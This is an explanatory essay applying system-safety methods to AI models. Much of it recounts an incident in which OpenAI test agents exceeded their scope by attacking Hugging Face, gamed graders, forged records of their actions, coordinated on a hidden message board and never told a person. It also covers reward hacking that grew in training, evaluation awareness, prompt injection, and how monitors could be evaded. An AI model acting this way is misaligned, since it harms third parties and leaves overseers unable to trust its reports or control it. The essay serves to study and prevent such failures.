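| Claim | Meaning | What would settle it |
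|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | H(M, c) is false for every c | One hazard refutes it, but no number of tests proves it |
| Unsafe somewhere | H(M, c) is true for at least one c | One demonstration proves it |
| Mostly unsafe | H(M, c) is true for most of the contexts people are likely to create | Tests, plus knowledge of how people use the model |
| Unable | Can(M, c, X) is false for every c | One success refutes it, but no number of tests proves it |

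Narayanan and Kapoor are most successful when they attack the claim that a component is safe everywhere. Almost any useful component, including a water valve, is unsafe somewhere, so proving this tells a buyer little. They make this point about *red teaming*, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. In their view, testers shouldn't ask whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes.

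People who call chlorine dangerous usually mean that it is mostly unsafe, because they know that plants have workers and that pipes leak. Making the same claim about an AI model requires information about its customers, which a tester who has only the model lacks. Whether the claim is true can also change without any change to the model, for example if thousands of customers connect it to their bank accounts.

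A claim of inability comes closest to being about the model alone. It is useful because some hazards require a particular ability. If a hazard can arise only when the model does X, then:

H(M, c) ⇒ Can(M, c, X)

A model that can't do a harmful task in any context is safe everywhere with respect to that task. A chess program will not write a phishing email, whatever scaffold someone puts around it. For a language model, it is hard to choose which task to rule out, because a model that can't plan a whole break-in may still write the one missing program for someone who can. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest assessing *marginal risk*, which is how much a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. This is a more practical standard than total inability, but it depends on what else is available.

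Testing for inability is also limited by numbers. Suppose testers make 300 attempts at X and all of them fail. By the rule for the Tempe route, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1 percent. An attacker who makes 300 attempts at that rate has this chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = about 95%

Even if every attack the testers try fails, an equally patient attacker could still get through. The risk depends heavily on whether the attacker can try again after a failure, which is determined by the system, not the model.

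A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* distinguishes a component's safety from the evidence for it. A metal rod makes a car equally safe whether or not anyone has written a safety standard for such rods, but the commenter thinks it would be foolish to use one without a standard. Similarly, a model may be unable to do something before anyone tests it, but a developer who hasn't tested it has no good reason to claim that it can't.

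### Capability thresholds

Several developers have set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise to add protections or delay a release. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules defined the Critical level for cyberattacks partly as the ability of a model with tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and treats it as having reached that level. The company restricts requests that could lead to advanced attacks, according to ASCII.jp's Japanese report on the launch, *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化*.

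When OpenAI assigns the level to a model, it means that someone could use the model for such attacks if nothing stopped them. It does not mean that the model is unsafe in any particular product, because the restrictions on requests are part of the system around the model. A developer can therefore use thresholds and still accept most of the valve argument. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers will be able to do, which is close to a threshold's purpose.

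The valve argument is a bigger problem for a developer whose model is *below* a threshold. The developer then releases the model with fewer protections, believing that nobody can get the dangerous ability out of it. That belief is justified only if testers tried hard enough to do so, including with tools that a determined customer might build.

Developers also make claims about what a model tends to do, not just what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the protections OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Because both models took the same test, this is good evidence that they differ, but it is weaker evidence about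 Astra in other circumstances.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a measured ability can depend on the scaffold, although it doesn't measure hazards. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

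The best score at the launch was 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A score that low doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved almost nothing, because the test measures how efficiently a model plays each level:

score = (moves by a person / moves by the model)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 moves where a person needs 10 scores only 1 percent on that level.

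On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for Astra with two different *harnesses*, the testers' word for scaffolds. The Standard harness is minimal and treats every developer's models alike, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history so the model can keep using it. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

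OpenAI had tried the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July and described the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That test used the public games, while the Astra scores come from a set that ARC Prize has not published, so the rows below are not exactly comparable.

| Model | Standard or official harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
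|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by about 80 percentage points. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. The better results also cost less. OpenAI's explanation, based on its work on Sol, is that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time, and removed the oldest moves once the record became too long.

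The same scores also depend heavily on the model. Preserving Sol's reasoning raised its score only to 38.3 percent. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent on the unpublished games and Astra scored 62.7 percent. The Decoder reports that in another test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with a harness that people had built by hand for a game they knew, but zero on an unfamiliar game. A scaffold can help a model use an ability it already has, and people can build their own solution into a scaffold, but neither gives a weak model a general ability to learn new games.

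Reports that compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent credit the model with a gain that came partly from the harness. TNW published this comparison without explaining the difference, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. March's 0.37 percent is best compared with the 62.7 percent, provided the test conditions stayed much the same in between. On that comparison, most of the six-month gain came from better models.

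The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses made specially for the test. That rule is sensible for measuring general intelligence but would be bad for testing whether a model can help someone break into a bank, because a thief can build a scaffold for that one purpose. Testers who used only a minimal harness at low effort would have put Astra at 17.5 percent on these games when 98 percent was possible. The same mistake in testing a dangerous ability could place a model below a threshold it had already passed.

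### One flaw in thousands of systems

Thousands of products can depend on one general-purpose model, and their makers can't examine its internals for flaws. A manufacturer may also sell the same faulty valve to many plants, but its customers can often inspect the valve themselves or buy from someone else.

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use a different program to decide which patients to see first, and that each program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a serious flaw in any year. On average, one hospital a year has a problem, and it can send urgent patients elsewhere. If the hospitals all use the same model, with the same chance of a flaw, nothing goes wrong in most years, but about once in 1,000 years they all have the problem at once. The long-run average is still one hospital a year, but the second arrangement is much worse because no hospital can take another's patients.

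A flaw shared by several products may be a hazard in only some of them. A model that sometimes outputs a made-up number does little harm in a program for writing stories but could kill someone in a program that calculates doses. The same camera model was far more dangerous in the car than in the shuttle. But the developer can repair a shared flaw in every product at once, while each customer can repair only its own product.

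A calculation with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose a flaw causes 1,000 incidents a year, spread evenly over all the products that use a model. The developer can change the model in a way that halves the incidents everywhere. Alternatively, customers can add a check to their own scaffolds that prevents 95 percent of the incidents in their product, but only a share *a* of them will do it. The fraction of incidents that remains is:

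with the change to the model: 0.5

with the local check: 1 − 0.95*a*

The change to the model is better if 0.5 is less than 1 − 0.95*a*, which means:

*a* < 0.5 / 0.95 = about 53%

The local check is almost twice as effective where people use it, but it prevents more incidents overall only if more than half of all customers adopt it.

| Customers who add the check | Incidents with the local check only | Incidents with both |
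|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 |
| 20% | 810 | 405 |
| 53% | about 500 | about 250 |
| 80% | 240 | 120 |
| All | 50 | 25 |

The last column assumes that the check still prevents 95 percent of the incidents that remain after the change to the model. That may be optimistic, because the model's developer and the makers of the check could both have handled the easy cases and missed the same difficult ones.

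Customers also differ, and the companies that add a safety check are probably the ones that were already careful. If 60 percent of customers adopt the check but account for only 30 percent of the incidents, it prevents 285 of the 1,000 and leaves 715. That is worse than the change to the model, although the check would look better if the calculation used the share of customers. The formula should therefore use the share of incidents that occur at customers who adopt the check.

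When misuse is deliberate, the people running the dangerous products do not want to add a check. Potential victims can still protect themselves, as companies do with email scanners, but then *a* is the share of the threatened harm that those defences cover.

The calculation also leaves out how each repair affects legitimate uses. A model that refused to write any email would produce no phishing emails, but almost nobody would buy it. If a change to the model makes it worse at legitimate work, every customer gets a worse model, including those whose products were never dangerous. A check added to one product inconveniences only that product's users, and the check's designers know what the product is for.

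## Components that adapt to their controls and to each other

People also adapt to their controls, and Leveson built STAMP for systems that involve many people. Shell's operators rewrote their instructions from one restart to the next, and managers at Bhopal raised an alarm's threshold. Leveson's 2004 paper describes a system as a process that keeps adjusting to its goals and surroundings. Following Rasmussen, she treats these adjustments as a search, so an engineer who knows what people are searching for should be able to predict where the adjustments will lead, and perhaps prevent that outcome.

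Learned components also adapt, because training is a search for behaviour that earns a high score. STAMP doesn't fail just because a component adapts. But a trained model differs from a workforce in ways that matter to its controllers, and it can adapt in ways that invalidate the tests they rely on.

### What a learned component changes

The most obvious difference is speed. The Bhopal plant took years to lose its protections. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began sending each other messages during a cybersecurity test. Within three hours of the first message on their main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. An indicator that managers check once a month is too slow to catch changes this fast.

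Numbers matter as well. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that 20,000 agents are running and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying something dangerous. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = about 86%

If the others can learn from that one, its attempt is no longer a rare event that concerns a single agent.

Many of the agents may also be copies of one model. Colleagues in a control room have different training and temperaments, so one may object to what another accepts. Copies are more likely to make the same mistake, as two temperature channels built to the same flawed specification would. They may also cooperate more easily than unrelated models would. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too terse to follow, perhaps because the sender and reader were the same or similar models working on similar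 tasks.

Training changes an AI component itself, whereas a bonus scheme changes some of what an employee does. Over very many graded attempts, training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, including things nobody meant to reward.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to help the people who run systems containing AI identify what could make them lose control. They argue that older methods of hazard analysis work best on systems that don't learn, adapt or develop new abilities, and that STPA suits AI better. They wrote prompts to help an analyst find AI-related causes in each part of a control loop, and demonstrated them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They covered only a simple loop during operation, and left systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their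 own training, and systems without a single controller to future work. Speed, numbers and copying matter most in those systems.

### Three kinds of adaptation

An AI component can change because its developer replaces the model, because the model reads or remembers something during a task, or because training optimises it for the measure used to judge it. Each of these kinds of change needs a different control.

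Change is easiest to see when a component is replaced. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked targets it had no permission to attack, while its successor, Astra, never did. Although this was an improvement, a customer who had designed safeguards around Sol's behavior would still have had to retest them, as a carmaker would after retraining a camera model.

A new model can also inherit a problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the model that did most of the damage had been in training while agents could misuse a shared service to exchange messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July. By 8 July, agents running on that model had found another way to do the same. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service.

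During a task, the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay the same, but the text it reads, including its own notes, changes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recounts a simple case in which testers hid instructions in an email and got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to give up a user's sensitive information.

The July incident is a larger example. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before an attack on another company began. Over 90 percent of them joined the attack. Nobody had retrained them or given them new tasks, but they had read each other's messages. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

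An assessment made before a task begins can't allow for this. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI relied on a judgement made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it goes on. He says each new ability or tool should prompt somebody to reconsider whether the task should continue. In Leveson's terms, the controller's process model was out of date.

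Optimisation against the measure happens mostly in training. OpenAI describes an agent that was told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it. The grader compared the copy with the original and rewarded the perfect match, so training made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the July model, it found that such cheating had increased as training went on, and that the agent had also increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems for tools it wasn't supposed to use.

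OpenAI's agent learned to cheat although nobody at the company wanted it to, and it didn't need a plan to do so. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen. But that count includes only cheats that somebody recognised, and training reinforces the cheats that earn a reward without anyone noticing.

Retesting and monitoring can deal with components that are replaced or that change during a task, provided the results are trustworthy. Optimisation against the measure is harder to control because it can affect those results.

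### When behaviour depends on the test

An engineer measuring the pressure in a tank may have to deal with a gauge that sticks or a signal that arrives late, but the pressure doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the gauge. A developer's process model of an AI model, however, rests largely on tests, and an AI model may be able to tell a test from real use. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

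Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The experiment did not measure how models behave when they recognise a test, and its models are now more than a year old. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that recognising a test makes a model less likely to break rules covertly.

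A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect on a developer's estimate. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, the testers will measure:

(1 − 0.8) × 2% = 0.4%

Running ten times as many tests makes the estimate of 0.4 percent more precise but does not move it closer to 2 percent. More trips of the same kind would at least have narrowed the uncertainty about the Tempe cars' true rate.

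People also behave better when an inspector is in the room. Regulators therefore make surprise visits and check records that the company keeps for other purposes, and developers can similarly examine real use or build tests from real tasks. This helps unless the developer then trains the model on the results. If training penalises every alarm from a monitor, there will be fewer alarms, but the developer can't tell from their number whether the model has stopped misbehaving or now misbehaves in ways the monitor can't detect.

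One precaution is to keep some feedback out of training. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. This may be why the agents in July made little effort to disguise theirs, even while some of them tried to falsify the record of their actions.

A test can also make a model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI ran the July tests with some safeguards off and with light, generic instructions to measure the most the models could do. In later, preliminary experiments, it found that giving models the scaffold and standing instructions from its commercial products could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. Like the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the result describes a model together with its scaffold.

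### Ashby's law

Leveson took her list of what every controller needs from Ross Ashby, who also proved a limit on what a controller can achieve, which he called the *law of requisite variety*. People sometimes use this law to argue that a person can't control a machine more capable than themselves.

Suppose 100 different disturbances can strike a system and the controller has 10 responses. The controller detects each disturbance and picks one response, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby's key assumption is that the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome.

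With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, the controller must use at least one response for 10 or more disturbances. By the assumption, those disturbances all lead to different outcomes, so at least 10 outcomes remain possible whatever the controller chooses.

fewest outcomes = disturbances / responses, rounded up

| Responses available | Fewest outcomes left from 100 disturbances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
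| 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 |

The controller can hold the system to a single outcome only if it has as many responses as there are disturbances.

The law doesn't imply that an overseer must match an AI model's abilities. It concerns the number of outcomes, whether or not they are harmful, and a safety constraint usually permits many. If 20 outcomes are acceptable, the bound requires only 100 / 20 = 5 responses. Blunt controls also break the assumption. Switching off a computer ends whatever program is running on it, so one response produces the same outcome for all 100 disturbances. Designers can reduce the number of disturbances in advance, as the online shop did by letting its model do only three things.

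The law does apply to an overseer who wants to keep a capable model working and correct each kind of mistake in its own way. The overseer needs roughly as many responses as there are kinds of mistake, and must be able to tell the mistakes apart, because two that look alike will get the same response. A monitor with only ten kinds of alarm therefore limits the staff who rely on it to ten responses, even if they could carry out more. If the model finds new ways to do its work, the overseers have to keep adding responses and ways to tell mistakes apart, or else rely more on switching things off and lose the work.

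The law does not cover whether anyone uses the right response in time. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alarm and the power to stop the test that caused it, but they decided that stopping was unnecessary.

### Programs that react to each other

Harmful interactions between automatic programs are older than language models. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, traces much of the fall to an investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts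 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, which made the investment firm's program sell faster.

The selling program worked as its owner had specified. Its process model treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. That is usually reasonable, but here the sellers' own trading made up part of the volume. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market stopped the slide. People could design that pause without understanding any of the programs, because it only had to respond to prices falling too fast. Economists still argue about how much the big sale mattered, and prosecutors later charged a London trader, saying his deceptive orders had contributed to the fall.

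Groups of language models can also develop properties that their members lack. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put agents in random pairs, asked each to choose a name from a list, and rewarded them if the names matched. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, but the groups still settled on a single name. Some groups strongly favoured particular names even when their agents had no preference when tested alone, so testing single agents could not have revealed the bias. The game was harmless and the agents had no tools, but in July 2026 a much larger group had both tools and a reason to cooperate.

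### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production machines and took private code and data.

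Several beliefs on which the controls depended were wrong.

| Who relied on it | Belief | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents in separate environments can't affect each other | They shared a service for installing software and used it to communicate |
| OpenAI | The agents can't reach the internet | They could, indirectly, through shared services |
| OpenAI | An agent can do its task in the intended way | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
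| On-call staff, 27 June | The test can safely continue | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before |
| OpenAI, 7 July | The rebuilt service is safe to use | Agents were exchanging messages on it the next day |
| The agents | A grader will read the record of their actions and reject a cheat | OpenAI used no such check |

Because of the last belief, the agents spent days looking for a way to fool a stricter grader than the real one, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out the answers that the test required, and METR thinks they could have submitted them and received full marks. If they had known the grader was less strict, many of them might have cheated quietly and stopped.

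Early accounts, such as Scientific American's in July, described the attack as a theft of answers, and OpenAI's report still gives that as the agents' aim. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and it judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60. The two motives overlap, and the exact proportions are unreliable because an AI model classified the agents and METR had no time to check its work closely.

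OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Responders to the June alarm found a similar board. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service, and an investigation found that they had taken control of the service. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or appreciate what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company concedes some early signals could have led to an earlier response. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July.

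The same pattern appeared at Moerdijk, where Shell also had reports of earlier trouble and drew the wrong conclusion. But the agents also built a control structure for themselves, which has no parallel at Moerdijk. One agent became coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others adopted words for claiming a task, pausing it or vetoing it. Some risked their own chance of success to collect information for the group. METR believes the group reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although it ran no experiment to confirm this.

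The group did enforce some constraints. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. But the group accepted an attack on the company holding the data.

None of the agents told a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that even considered it. Suppose each of 1,200 independent agents had a 1 percent chance of reporting what it saw. The chance that all would stay silent is:

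0.99¹'²⁰⁰ = about 6 in a million

So either the chance was far below 1 percent, or the agents' decisions were not independent. Both are plausible for copies of one model reading the same messages. The organisers of a conspiracy of 1,200 people would have to worry about informers. Some of the agents that considered reporting saw no way to do it, and a few posted their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI could have given them a way to contact a person, though it isn't certain from the transcripts that they would have used it.

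The agents also damaged the feedback that investigators needed afterwards. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained forged entries. All the forgeries METR found were small trials aimed at the automatic grader rather than people, but METR can't rule out that it missed better ones.

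METR's own process model has another weakness. Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't point out that an agent's action was plainly malicious. They saw no sign that Sol lied to them but aren't confident that they would have noticed.

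### A failure of the system or of the models

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, published on his personal site, Vivek Haldar attributes the incident mainly to a lack of basic safeguards around the model, which can't affect anything until somebody connects it to tools. A lot of evidence supports this. OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, let them share a service, switched off protections and kept going after an alarm. It also reports that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Woodward, one of the experts Scientific American interviewed, called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agents get so far.

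Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the same events as a clear example of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend. Strong evidence also supports this reading. The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as out of scope but continued anyway, and OpenAI found that cheating had risen during training. A security gap alone doesn't explain the attack, since an employee who found one at work would not usually use it to break into another company.

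OpenAI's report contains lessons under both headings, but its own chronology makes it hard to accept its description of the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in training as well as in tests, and had taken control of the shared service before the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their own models broke into real systems during testing.

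If OpenAI had closed every route out of the test environment, the agents would have kept cheating, but Hugging Face would have been safe. OpenAI tried to close the routes on 6 July, but the repair lasted two days. If the agents had given up on impossible tasks or asked for help, the leaky service would have done no harm. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part, but training had not made that response common. Either repair, to the environment or to the agents' behaviour, would have been enough if it had worked every time. Neither can be relied on to do so, which is a good reason to attempt both.

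The hundredfold drop under commercial conditions fits both readings too. The instructions and scaffold are part of the system, so a system engineer can count the drop as a success. But it also means the models' restraint depended heavily on their instructions. Even a low rate for a single agent may be too high when tens of thousands of agents can find each other's messages. OpenAI's figure also comes from preliminary experiments, and it doesn't show how a large group would behave under the same instructions.

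A STAMP analyst could remove the conflict by including training within the system boundary. The tendency to cheat then results from another poorly controlled process, with the training team as the controller and a grader that rewards copied answers as the faulty sensor. Although this risks calling everything a control problem, as with Leveson's general statement about accidents, here it leads to specific questions, such as who checks what the grader rewards and who can stop a training run when cheating increases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to ask similar questions after serious incidents, tracing an agent's apparent motives back to the conditions of its training and use. METR's investigation of this incident didn't extend to training.

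OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to cover training and testing. It says the new monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate applies to models that had never trained under this monitor. If OpenAI penalised future models for setting it off, they might learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour it is meant to detect.

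## The AI developer as the system under analysis

A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, boundary or list of commands for an analyst to start from. A company that builds such models is easier to analyze, because its managers can decide which losses they won't accept, and its staff can approve a change, withdraw a permission or stop an agent. Some researchers have therefore applied system safety methods to the developer, treating its AI agents as part of the process it has to control.

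In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study a company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent can change the company's programs and computers, and perhaps the tools that test and monitor it. The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop such changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could also lose control because its reviewers can't keep up with the changes, even if the agent doesn't resist human control.

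### A company built from public documents

The researchers had no access to a real developer's operations, so they modeled a generic developer on public material, including the safety rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and legislation. This hypothetical company monitors its agents automatically, restricts where at least some of them can run, and normally has a person review the code they write before it is merged into the shared codebase. The researchers looked for what could still go wrong at a company that is fairly careful in these ways.

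They ruled out calculating probabilities because nobody has enumerated the steps by which a company might lose control, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models tend to do are immature. Instead, they used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming developed in 2015, to check an early description of the system for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. They also used STPA to look for unsafe commands and FRAM to look for ordinary variations that could reinforce each other.

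The six losses are the company's intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over its own infrastructure and code. Harm to outsiders is not listed separately because the researchers treat it as a loss to society, a larger system, though they admit that leaving it out seems to understate the stakes. If a chemical company drew up its list this way, poisoning its neighbours would count only as legal and reputational damage.

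The eight hazards appear below with invented examples.

| Hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task needs | An agent correcting a web page can read customer records |
| AI output enters the codebase without an effective independent check | A tired reviewer approves 2,000 lines unread |
| Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before a person sees it | A filter discards the one alert that mattered |
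| Safeguards don't match the model's abilities or autonomy | A monitor built for short tasks watches a day-long one |
| The AI works on a problem beyond what anyone has validated it for | An agent tested on websites reconfigures a data centre |
| The AI acts faster than overseers can detect and intervene | An agent deletes backups before an alert arrives |
| The AI influences the tests, monitors or training data used to judge it | An agent rewrites a test that it keeps failing |
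| Dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or reversal | Payroll stops if someone switches the agent off |

The third hazard fits poorly with Leveson and Thomas's rule that a hazard must be a state the system never needs to be in. People at the generic company can examine only tens of cases a week, so AI filters remove most alerts before anyone reads them. The company is therefore in this hazardous state almost permanently unless reviewers can also see unfiltered records, as the researchers' corresponding constraint requires.

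### What the published rules leave out

Using STECA, the researchers listed 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about access controls, restricted environments and monitoring, but much less detailed about who governs them.

The documents name no one as responsible for maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model in use, or reporting incidents to the regulator. They also describe a filter that blocks any command not on an approved list, but they don't name anyone who maintains the list. Engineers could add one reasonable exception after another, and reviewers who check each change separately might never notice how much the list had grown.

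The researchers also found a named official who can widen a deployment by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. However, their table lists the same official as able to restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer for a model already in use, because the company has some ability to pause it or fall back on a weaker, more trusted model, but the documents don't identify who decides.

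The researchers acknowledge that a company may have such a person without saying so publicly. Combining several companies' documents can also hide a gap, because one company may name an official whom another lacks. The researchers expect other analysts to draw a different control structure from the same sources. People who know a system can reduce the guesswork. For example, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) used participants' maps of a system to inform an STPA, but it starts from registers of algorithms and doesn't examine an AI developer.

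### Stopping an agent too late

The STPA diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent itself, which acts on the company's code. The researchers examined seven commands and highlighted one unsafe control action, in which the safety team stops the agent after it has produced something harmful. The team may have received the alert late, or may have recognised the danger at once but waited for approval. Other programs may have picked up the harmful code by then, in which case stopping the agent doesn't undo the damage.

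The generic company's reviewers see a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends, a figure that OpenAI published for its own monitoring. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute and begins new work straight away. By the time someone looks at the case, it has taken this many more actions:

10 actions per minute × 30 minutes = 300 actions

The delay is longer for anything the agent did early in a long session, because the 30 minutes start only when the session ends. For a given action, the number of later actions is:

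actions per minute × (minutes left in the session + review lag)

If the agent does something dangerous at the start of a four-hour session, it performs another 10 × (240 + 30) = 2,700 actions before anyone reviews the case.

Whether 300 actions are too many depends on what they are, since reading 300 files may do no harm but a single command can delete a backup. If the company decides it can tolerate only 20, it could shorten the lag to two minutes or slow the agent to one action every 90 seconds. It could also require approval for the most dangerous kinds of action. That works only for a small share of actions, because people who approve hundreds of routine requests soon stop reading them.

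The stop command also has to work. In the researchers' scenarios, it can fail because the agent has started other programs that keep running, or because the shutdown needs the agent's cooperation. Cutting the agent's network connection or cancelling its passwords may be more reliable. Stopping a harmless agent is also a problem, because after several false alarms the engineers may resist the next stop.

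A language model generated about 250 of these scenarios, and a separate instance grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers checked the results, but they warn that using the model may have influenced which dangers they considered. They didn't rank the dangers because they lacked data on how often each might occur.

### Controls that wear out

With FRAM, the researchers looked at how good controls could weaken through ordinary use. They found four patterns.

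Several controls, each meant to catch what the others miss, can gradually weaken together because the same policies govern the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, managers grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and send more code to the same number of reviewers.

A new model can suddenly weaken the controls, because engineers tuned the monitoring to the old model's behavior and the new one may be more capable or make different mistakes.

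An agent reads existing code before it writes more. If earlier agents wrote much of that code, including its tests, a mistake they repeated may come to look like the company's normal practice.

In the last pattern, a reviewer who reads the explanation an agent submits with its code tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims, instead of asking what the code should do. The researchers think even careful reviewers are susceptible to this.

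All four patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues inferred them from documents, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. The effect on reviewers would be fairly easy to test. A developer could plant faults in code, show reviewers the code with or without the agent's explanation, and count the faults they find.

FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. The agents that tried to forge records of their actions before the Hugging Face attack don't fit that assumption. The four patterns can occur without such behaviour, but an analyst who used only FRAM could miss an agent working around the controls.

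### When AI does the overseeing

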